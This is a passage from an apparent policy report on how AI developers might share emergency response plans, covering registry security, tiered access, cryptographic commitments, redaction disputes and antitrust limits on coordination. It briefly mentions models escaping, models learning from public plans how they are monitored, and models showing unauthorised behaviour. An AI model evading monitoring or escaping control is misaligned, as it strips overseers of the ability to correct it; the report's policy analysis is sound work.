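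A rival state that obtained a developer's plan would learn about capabilities as well as weaknesses. If the developer adds a trigger for AI-designed viruses, it probably expects to build a model that can design them. The dependencies listed in the plan show which supplier an attacker should disable first. A government's plan could reveal how much damage it would tolerate before responding. Mengesha expects rivalry to make governments less willing to share assessments, thresholds and vulnerabilities across borders.

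Public plans may also end up in the training data for later models, which could then learn in general terms how people monitor them.

Leaving the location of a one-gigawatt computing cluster out of a plan would protect very little. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that a cluster of this size makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, and that satellite data can often reveal its power source.

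### The risk of storing plans together

Sending every organisation a copy of all the plans would be riskier than keeping them in one registry, even though a single break-in at the registry could expose them all. Suppose each of 20 organisations has an independent 2% chance per year of a break-in that exposes the plans it stores. If all 20 hold the full set, the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). If only the registry holds the full set, and it is as secure as each of the organisations, the chance is 2%. The registry would attract more attackers, but it would still be safer than copying if its risk were 16 times as high. This advantage depends on giving each organisation only the parts of other plans that it needs.

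The registry's own analysis of the gaps between its 560 plans would be its most dangerous document, because an attacker could use it to find those gaps without reading the plans. Mengesha would restrict this analysis to the authority and the relevant organisations. The authority could also store it separately from the plans and delete each entry once the gap is closed.

Organisations that hold developers' secrets already attract attackers. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. The March theft had little to do with AI secrets, but a registry should expect attacks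 like the one in May.

### Sorting the fields by reader

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to be publicly transparent except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield applies this test to information about training. For instance, a company could state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments but tell only its government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached.

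The fields of a response plan can be split in a similar way. In this table, peers are the other organisations with a part in the same scenario. (The sorting is a suggestion, and a particular scenario might need a different one.)

| Field | Widest reader | Reason | Part to restrict further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Public | Victims need to know which warnings count and where to send them | Monitoring rules: internal |
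| Threshold | Public | Outsiders can judge whether it is too high | Figures an attacker could stay below: government |
| Standard of evidence | Public | It helps others predict decisions and reveals little about defences | Unpublished test results: government |
| Trade-offs | Public | People who bear a risk should know that the company accepts it | Exact time limits: peers |
| End | Public | Customers and competitors need to know what must happen before work resumes | Remaining weaknesses: government |
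| Decision-maker and deadline | Peers | Partners must know whom to call, but a public list helps impostors | Private contact details: internal |
| Action | Peers | Partners rely on the affected services | Passwords and shutdown commands: internal |
| Notification | Peers | Partners need to know when they will hear | Secure contact details: only those who will use them |
| Dependencies | Peers | Partners have to carry out these steps, but a public list shows attackers whom to disable | Weaknesses at a supplier: government and that supplier |
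| Options | Government | Fallbacks show how the preferred measure could fail | Untested ideas: internal |
| Resources | Government | The figures show how many incidents would overwhelm the staff | Staff names and rotas: internal |

No field has to be entirely internal. Even the signal, which contains the most sensitive details, includes something that the public needs.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety information by subject. Governments would receive everything, including details of how developers train their models. Competitors and independent experts would receive only information about risks, incidents and safeguards. The safeguards include escalation procedures and plans for responding to malicious use of a model's biological capabilities, so competitors would see part of a response plan. Kolt and colleagues accept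 that the categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard but also improves the product.

Each restriction makes coordination harder, but keeping monitoring rules internal does the least harm, because others can still prepare for the response, though they have to trust that the monitoring works. If only governments see a developer's options and resources, a cloud provider might agree to leave an escaped model running for 12 hours while the developer searches for copies, without knowing that the developer has too few engineers to finish in time. An agency that had read the developer's plan could advise the provider not to wait, without revealing the number of engineers.

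Sharing deadlines only with peers hurts organisations outside the exchange, such as a hospital deciding whether to disconnect its systems. The developer could reduce this harm by publishing an upper limit, such as "within a week", while giving peers the exact procedure.

Competitors need the standard of evidence more than any other field in a response plan. In the ambiguous case of the assurance game, Developer A held back its model only if it knew that Developer B acted on suspicion. If B shows its standard only to the government, A lacks that knowledge and continues towards release.

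### Tiered access, delays and labels

Access can be divided more finely than into four groups of readers. A cloud provider needs to know how a developer would ask it to shut down a machine, but a competing developer does not. Kolt and colleagues suggest dividing information within government too, so a biosecurity agency might receive reports that other agencies do not. They also suggest letting developers receive information only if they contribute some. This gives developers a reason to take part, but a strict version would exclude a company such as Hugging Face, which might need a warning even if it has no dangerous models to report on.

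Kolt and colleagues also propose removing a developer's name from reports that could damage its reputation. This can work for lessons from an incident, although readers may guess the name when only a few companies could have run the tests. It is useless for most response plans, because readers can't use a plan to predict a developer's behaviour without knowing which developer it belongs to.

Delayed release suits information that becomes less sensitive over time. A developer could publish each plan a year after replacing it, or publish the results of a drill after fixing the faults found in it. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had followed the plan, although they would see the plan too late to prepare for it.

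Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol to show how far a recipient may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains its four main labels:

- **Red:** only the people in the conversation or meeting.
- **Amber:** people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- **Green:** the recipient's wider community, but not through public channels.
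- **Clear:** anyone.

A label that is too strict can make a plan useless. If a developer marks its emergency procedure red and shows it to a cloud provider's head of security, that person is not allowed to pass it to the night shift, who would have to use it. The stricter form of amber would probably be better. The labels are only a convention, so a developer that wants a legal remedy for leaks also needs a confidentiality agreement.

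Plans held by a government need protection from public-records requests. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, but the act exempts confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers at least information that its owner customarily and actually keeps private and that the government received under an assurance of privacy. An agency running a registry should therefore give that assurance in writing.

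A 2002 law on critical infrastructure offers stronger protection. When a company voluntarily submits information under the law, agencies may not release it in response to records requests. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Congress wrote the law with systems such as power grids in mind, so a grid operator's plan would fit more easily than an AI developer's. In California, SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, along with developers' assessments of risk from internal use of their models. It doesn't exempt voluntary response plans, so a plan's author would have to rely on more general exemptions.

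### Committing to a plan without showing it

A developer may want to prove later what its plan was without showing it to anyone now. It could do this with a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the document gives a completely different result. The developer would take four steps:

1. It writes the plan, for example: "We will withdraw the model if 3 of 10 test attacks succeed."
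2. It generates a long random value and places this in front of the plan.
3. It computes the hash of the two together and publishes the 64 characters.
4. After an incident, it publishes the plan and the random value. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The random value is necessary because plans can be easy to guess. Without it, a competitor that knew the wording could hash the sentence with each whole number from 0 to 10 and find the match in at most 11 attempts. With a 256-bit random value, the competitor would also have to guess which of about 10⁷⁷ possible values was used.

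The developer cannot substitute another plan later, because nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 hash. It could also hash each field separately with a different random value, so that after an incident it could reveal its deadline while keeping its resources secret. A registry that stored only hashes would have almost nothing worth stealing.

This would have helped with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company met in November based on what it expected from future models. If Anthropic had published a hash of a detailed standard for "expect" months earlier, it could have revealed the standard in November and proved that it hadn't changed it to suit the announcement.

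But others can't prepare for a plan when they can see only its hash, and they can't check whether the plan is honest or feasible. A developer might even publish the hashes of a strict plan and a lax one, and later reveal whichever matched its behaviour. To prevent this, the registry could accept only one hash per scenario and require the developer to reveal the plan after an incident.

### Comparing thresholds in secret

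Two developers may want to know which of them would act first without revealing their thresholds. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed a similar problem about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Suppose both developers use the same danger scale from 1 to 5. Developer A would hold back its model at level 3, and Developer B at level 4. They could compare these numbers as follows:

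1. A writes a 1 for every level at which it would hold back and a 0 for every other level. The list is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.
2. A encrypts each entry so that only A can read it, and sends the list to B.
3. B picks the fourth entry, because B's threshold is 4. It scrambles the encryption again so that A cannot recognise the entry. Some encryption methods allow this without the key and without changing the content.
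4. B returns the entry. A decrypts it, finds a 1, and tells B.

Both developers now know that A would hold back no later than B. An answer of 0 would have meant that B would act first. Neither has seen the other's number, but A can work out from the answer that B's threshold is at least 3, and B can work out that A's is at most 4. Repeated comparisons would reveal more. On a scale of 100 levels, B could find A's exact threshold with seven well-chosen comparisons, so the developers should limit how many each may request.

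The same method can compare deadlines. In the escaped-model case, it would show that the cloud provider would erase the machines before the agency's order to preserve them arrived. To fix the clash, someone would still have to read the plans and discover that most of the agency's delay comes from waiting for the developer's report.

Secure comparison also cannot check that the numbers are genuine. B could enter a 2 and then wait until level 5 to respond. The developers could require B to prove that it entered the same number it used to make its published hash, but that number could also be false.

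### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic recently tested what happens when outsiders receive conclusions without most of the evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes 11 weeks of research between August and October. A small team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

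Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid accelerating other AI developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

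The remaining evidence is much less precise than the headline estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That is plausible, but METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several reasonable interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot see it.

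The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out uncertainty that mattered for a trigger. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Since Anthropic's threshold was a doubling, a government relying on the public version would have thought the company was more clearly below it than the company itself did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

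Anthropic does not redact everything it could. METR researchers also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, which concerns models that act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed that review altogether, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report, so it probably contained fewer secrets that would help a competitor.

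The dispute reached the British parliament on 27 November, when the chair of a House of Commons committee asked for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers. White (2026), who heads the company's UK office, accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the report but not a reason to withhold it from a committee in confidence.

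Byrne has a good point. The committee doesn't build AI models, so Anthropic's reason for keeping the evidence from competitors applies to the committee only if its members or staff might leak it. That risk is real, since one leak would give competitors the information permanently. Anthropic could reduce it by letting a few members read the report in a secure room without keeping copies.

Most of a response plan should be easier to share than METR's evidence. A competitor may learn how to train a better model from Anthropic's research data, but not from the fact that a committee has four hours to decide whether to pause.

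#### Redaction rules in AI laws

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish certain documents but lets them make redactions where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require an independent reader to check whether the redactions were necessary. New York's RAISE Act also permits redactions.

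Under the European code of practice, signatories give the AI Office an unredacted framework. They also publish a summary if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out details whose publication would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. This arrangement is close to the split between government and public in the table above, but it has no level for cloud providers or other peers.

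Anthropic agreed voluntarily to publish METR's assessment, which none of these rules required. METR's right to disclose the redactions came from its arrangement with Anthropic. A registry's terms could give the same right to everyone who reviews a plan.

### The case for openness

Secrecy also hides weak plans. OpenAI had published its August procedure, so an outsider could notice that no single person was responsible for ordering a pause, though they could not tell that the automatic stop would fail. A developer with nobody on standby has more reason to hide its resources than one with a full team, but a reader can't tell the two redactions apart.

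In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, argues more broadly for publication. Competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is so hard, both socially and legally. Publication also brings in outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than the companies from moving fast. It also lets readers judge the evaluators, whereas if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly one without anybody noticing.

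Cotra writes about evidence of risk, which is less useful to attackers than a response plan. The argument about competitors still applies to plans, because a private exchange would face the same social and legal obstacles. Cotra also accepts that evaluators will have to withhold some commercial secrets. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, had to withhold a great deal.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would go much further. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the group's plan for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly and let each other see all AI research. Roughly, every researcher could see or run anything that any other researcher could. No company would lose ground by being the only one to reveal its methods. But the plan depends on an arms-control agreement between the two governments, so a small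 registry could not adopt it alone.

Cryptographers have a more practical rule, which Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883: a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Monitoring rules and passwords resemble a key, since staff can change them overnight if they leak. But an attacker can exploit a slow decision without having read the plan, so the developer would do better to speed up the decision than to hide how long it takes.

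An outside reviewer with access to the whole plan could publish short answers about the parts that must stay secret, such as whether the people on standby exist and whether they met the deadline in the last drill. If they missed it, the developer could have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to correct the problem before the reviewer published the answer.

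## Competition-law limits on exchange between developers

Even if developers could exchange plans securely, their lawyers might tell them not to. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that limit competition. A developer and a power company can usually discuss their plans freely because they don't compete. Two developers that tell each other when they would hold back a model take a much bigger legal risk, since holding back a model also means selling less.

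### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. The per se rule covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, which courts condemn without considering the reasons for them. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Courts use the rule of reason in most cases, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

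Suppose three developers agree not to release any new models for three months. Under the per se rule, a plaintiff has to prove only the agreement. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must also show that the agreement harmed competition, and the developers can point to its benefits.

Either test requires an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to hold back a model does not violate Section 1, even if four others independently decide to do the same. But a court can infer an agreement from what companies told one another and what they did next, even without a signed contract.

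The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all sue, and private customers can recover three times their losses. A promise of leniency from the federal agencies therefore protects a company from only some of those who could sue it.

### Four uses of a plan

The table ranks four things a developer could do with its response plan. The ratings are judgements based on cases from other industries.

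| Act | Agreement between competitors? | Probable test under Section 1 | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish its own plan | No, if it decides alone | None | Low |
| Give its plan to a regulator | No | None | Low |
| Exchange plans privately with competitors | A court might infer one | Rule of reason | Medium; higher if the plans reveal future releases |
| Agree with competitors to act on the plans | Yes | Per se rule, if the court sees a restriction of output | High |

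Publishing a plan becomes riskier if the plan depends on what competitors do. In 2004 Valassis, a company that printed newspaper coupons, told investors that it would stop undercutting its only major competitor, but would resume the price war if the competitor kept undercutting it. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. The agency used a law against unfair methods of competition, which did not require it to show that the competitor had accepted.

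"We will hold back our model if our competitors hold back theirs" is similar in form to what Valassis said, and so is Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down. A developer has a better reason than Valassis to say such things in public, because the public bears the risk of an accident. Tying the plan to a test result would still be legally safer than tying it to a competitor's behaviour.

Developers can safely give a plan to a regulator as long as the regulator does not pass promises between competitors. They may also lobby together for new rules. But informal approval from officials does not protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices. Similarly, if developers went beyond the White House Accord and agreed on release dates, they could not rely on the president's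 support for the accord.

### When an exchange becomes evidence

Most court rulings on information exchange concern prices or wages. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. They had not agreed to charge the same prices, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because the companies supplied about 90% of the regional market and the exchange helped keep prices stable.

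The court was more cautious in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). It said that exchanging price information does not always harm competition and can improve it, so courts should consider the structure of the industry and the type of information exchanged.

*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) shows how a court does this. Fourteen oil companies had shared data on what they paid their professional staff. A federal appeals court allowed an employee's lawsuit to continue, and explained which features make an exchange more suspicious:

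- the market has few competitors;
- the information concerns current or future plans;
- it identifies individual companies;
- the public cannot see it;
- the companies meet to discuss it.

A private exchange of response plans between developers would have all five features. In its favour, the plans would not contain prices, and many would cover emergencies that may never happen. The wording of the plans also matters. A developer could write that it will withhold a model until three outside experts confirm that its safeguards work, or that it will move its March release to June. Both statements describe a delay, but a competitor could use only the second to time the launch of a rival product.

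The features in *Todd* also conflict with information security. Publishing a plan lowers the legal risk because customers as well as competitors can use the information. But publishing would also help attackers, so developers might share the most sensitive parts privately, which a court would view less favorably.

Suppose Developers A and B exchange plans in January, and in March both hold back models after ambiguous test results. A plaintiff would claim they had agreed to hold back. Similar behaviour alone would not prove this, so the court would look for other signs, such as whether holding back would have been against each company's interest if the other had not done the same. In the assurance game, a developer holds back only because it expects the other to. The exchange is useful because it creates that expectation, but a plaintiff could cite this effect as evidence of an agreement.

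A's best defence would be a record showing that it would have held back the model whatever B did. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed training pauses in September 2026, and each could point to unauthorised behaviour by its own models. But a developer that would hold back its model regardless does not need to see its competitor's plan.

Plans for containing an accident carry much less risk under competition law. If two developers agree to preserve the records of an escaped model, they don't reduce the supply of anything customers want to buy.

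### Safety as a defence

Developers would reply that they had held back their models to protect the public. An association of engineers tried a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Its ethics code barred members from competing on price, and it argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In passing the act, Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so companies could not defend themselves by arguing that competition is harmful in their industry.

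This is a serious obstacle because developers argue for a joint pause on the grounds that competition makes AI dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because an AI catastrophe could harm many people who never bought the product. Courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, or in industries where the product requires cooperation. In a 1984 case on televised college football, the Supreme Court used the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist without agreed rules. The comparison with AI is weak, since developers can and do release models without agreeing on a pause.

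Developers would have a better case if the exchange improved competition. Customers might buy more AI services if they knew that developers and cloud companies could restore service quickly after an accident. This argument could help justify exchanging emergency plans, but it is harder to make for a general slowdown.

### Coordinated pausing

The most developed proposal for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. They would all investigate the capability, add safeguards, and resume once they met set safety thresholds.

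Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and the legal risk depends on which one developers choose:

| Version | How it works | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to test models, report failures to one another and pause | Considerable risk of per se condemnation |
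| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | No violation |

Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties would help keep developers from cheating on the pausing agreement, but they would also create a legal problem. As Felstead points out, they would prove that the developers had an agreement and show its terms.

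Using a mutual auditor does not fully avoid the competition-law risk. A court could still treat the developers' separate contracts with the auditor as one joint agreement if each developer signed only because it knew the others were signing the same contract. Felstead thinks an independent auditor applying objective tests would strengthen the argument for the rule of reason. The auditor should therefore have little discretion and, ideally, no financial interest in which developers pause.

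Published response plans could make voluntary pausing more useful, because each developer would know in advance when the others intended to pause. No developer would have any obligation to the others, so the legal risk would stay fairly low. However, a developer could abandon its plan if it expected to gain by doing so.

OpenAI's charter shows how a promise made alone can lead to an agreement. The company says it will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", which could violate Section 1.

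### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to improve their models more slowly. The suit makes a single claim under Section 1 and seeks triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs also want to represent other paying subscribers.

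The plaintiffs say Amodei made the offer on 12 September, in the essay calling for companies to pace the frontier. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it the same day, which the plaintiffs treat as acceptance. They also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

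Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on named executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew their conduct might be illegal. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The claimed loss is unusual because the subscription price did not rise. The plaintiffs say customers pay partly for continuing improvements, so they get less for the same money if those slow down. As an invented example, suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and a slowdown makes it worth 5% less. Each customer loses $12 a year, or $36 once damages are tripled. With ten million customers, the companies would owe $360 million for one year. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement has not yet had time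 to affect the models on sale.

The meetings are probably better evidence of a conspiracy than the endorsements. An executive can endorse an essay without promising its author anything, and the Supreme Court has held that parallel conduct does not establish a conspiracy. But companies that work together for weeks have an opportunity to make promises, and what they said in the meetings may decide the case.

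The case also shows that if companies published matching response plans, a plaintiff could call one plan an offer and the next an acceptance, even if each company had written its plan alone.

When Levine last updated the account on 3 October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had responded. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court had scheduled an initial conference for 23 December. The court had not allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers and had not decided whether there was an agreement.

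### The waiver debate

Amodei had written that it would help if the government mediated between the companies or at least enabled them to talk. The government would not need to take part in the talks, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

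People disagree about how far competition law limits exchange between developers partly because they have different kinds of exchange in mind. Under current law, developers can probably tell each other about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, but agreeing on when to release models would be much riskier. Even if the federal agencies granted a waiver, customers could still sue.

Some evidence suggests that legal worries already prevent useful conversations. Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ...". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Schnabel and Crane, uses this case to argue for a change in the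 law. The case resembles the gap that Mengesha describes, since the companies discussed how to identify distillation but not how to respond to it. Schnabel and Crane admit that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating, so a clearer law might not be enough.

In April the Trump administration pledged to help companies work together against distillation, a narrow kind of coordination, but Schnabel and Crane wrote in August that the antitrust agencies had issued no guidance on AI security. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, may be open to general guidance. Felstead (2026) reports in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Ferguson, before he became chair, voted against withdrawing the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors. That vote does not show that he would accept a joint slowdown.

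In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies that slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One worried that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another, citing the *Professional Engineers* ruling, objected to asking agencies to weigh safety against competition at all. The Chamber chose the experts and quotes them anonymously, so their answers are better evidence of which arguments antitrust specialists find persuasive than of how common each view is.

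### Possible legal remedies

#### Guidelines and review letters

Updating the agencies' guidelines would be a fairly quick improvement. The 2000 version described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another covered joint research that faced at least three independent competitors. The leading AI developers might not have qualified for either. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, but in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to address AI safety and security specifically in any new guidelines.

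The agencies could state in new guidelines that they will judge an exchange of response plans under the rule of reason, and give examples of safe and unsafe contents. A judge might find the guidelines persuasive, but they would not bind customers or state attorneys general.

A company can also describe a proposed arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. Schnabel and Crane object that such reviews often take months, which is too slow when researchers have found an urgent problem. The delay matters much less for response plans, because companies would exchange them before an emergency. A registry could get a letter for its standard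 form and rules, and its members could then file plans without a new review each time.

#### Existing laws

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge certain joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if companies notify the government. It could cover developers that sign a contract to design a shared test. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it probably would not cover a joint pause unless Congress added a narrow exception, as Felstead suggests.

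A closer precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats and defences without violating antitrust law. The law focuses on traditional cybersecurity, and most AI accidents would fall outside it. It also lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then revived it with a short extension. In June 2026 ArcaMax reported that political objections to CISA, the cybersecurity agency, were helping to delay a long-term renewal. A registry should not rely on this law, because it may lapse again.

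Another route is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out voluntary agreements or "plans of action" that the government has approved for national defence, a term that includes some emergency preparedness. The government used such agreements to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Act might cover an emergency exchange on AI, but government officials would have to sponsor and supervise it.

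#### A new exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a broader exemption on 23 July 2026, alongside a matching bill in the House. Schnabel and Crane support it, and the Law Reform Institute, through which they had developed an earlier proposal, advised the sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) has separate rules for two kinds of cooperation:

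- Companies could exchange information or help about a covered risk, if they did so in good faith and only to address that risk.
- They could agree to delay or limit a model's development or release to reduce a covered risk, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

A private exchange of response plans would probably fall under the rule on information and not require notice. If the developers then agreed to follow the plans together, they would have to notify the department. This matches the legal distinction between exchanging plans and agreeing to act on them, but it could be hard to apply. A developer that delays its own model after receiving a competitor's plan might not know whether it has joined an agreement.

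The covered risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons, serious disruption of infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that dangerously improves itself. Most of the scenarios in this field would fall under these risks, but Mengesha's example of psychological harm building up among users probably would not. Developers exchanging plans for that case would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

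A company that used the exemption would have to prove that it qualified. Only an insubstantial part of its conduct could have a purpose other than safety, and it would need internal controls on how it used what it learned. Even then, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the overall risk. These safeguards make abuse harder, but they could also expose an honest company to a long and expensive lawsuit. A developer whose plan depends on whether it has a commercial lead might also struggle to show that safety was its only purpose.

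One supporter of the bill, Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI, says in a press release from Senator Banks's office (2026) that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". If developers still refused to share emergency plans under such a law, it would be easier to see why.

#### A legal duty

Congress could also require developers to stop when their models crossed certain thresholds, so that they would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. A regulator would have to write thresholds that stay useful as models change, and the duty would not stop developers outside the United States.

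Congress could start with a smaller duty to file a response plan and let the registry show competitors certain fields. This would protect the exchange without requiring companies to agree on when to pause. Companies that wanted to coordinate a pause would still need an exemption from competition law.

### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Companies can engage in a concerted practice without reaching a full agreement. If competitors exchange sensitive information and stay in the market, European courts presume that they use what they learned, and a single meeting can be enough to trigger this presumption. A private exchange of release plans would therefore be at least as risky in Europe as in the United States.

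Article 101 can allow an agreement that improves products or technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must also not restrict competition more than necessary or eliminate it from much of the market. A narrow plan for handling emergencies might meet these conditions, but an open-ended slowdown would be harder to justify.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. The carmakers had discussed the technology at regular technical meetings. The Commission objected to their agreement to hold back a better product, not to all technical cooperation. AI developers that agreed on a minimum level of safety would be in a stronger legal position than the carmakers, since each could still exceed it. An agreement to limit how capable models become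 would be more like the carmakers' agreement, even if its purpose were safety.

### Commercial reasons to withhold plans

A developer might keep its plan private even if every exchange were legal. Suppose its plan requires a pause of at least 30 days after a serious incident. A competitor that learns of an incident on 1 March knows that the developer cannot resume before 31 March, and can spend the month offering the developer's customers annual contracts. If the plan also states how long the final safety tests take, a competitor that hears when the tests began can estimate the launch date.

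Sharing a plan could also weaken a developer's bargaining position with suppliers and regulators. If a developer promises to keep computing power in reserve for emergencies, a cloud company knows that the developer must buy it and can ask for a higher price. Regulators might turn the developer's voluntary promise into a legal minimum. These risks are greatest for the most detailed plans, which are also the most useful to others.

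A registry could reduce the competition-law risks of exchanging plans by giving competitors date ranges instead of exact dates and withholding the size of reserves. It could not remove these risks, because a competitor that can predict when a developer will hold back a model can also predict when that developer will be out of the market.

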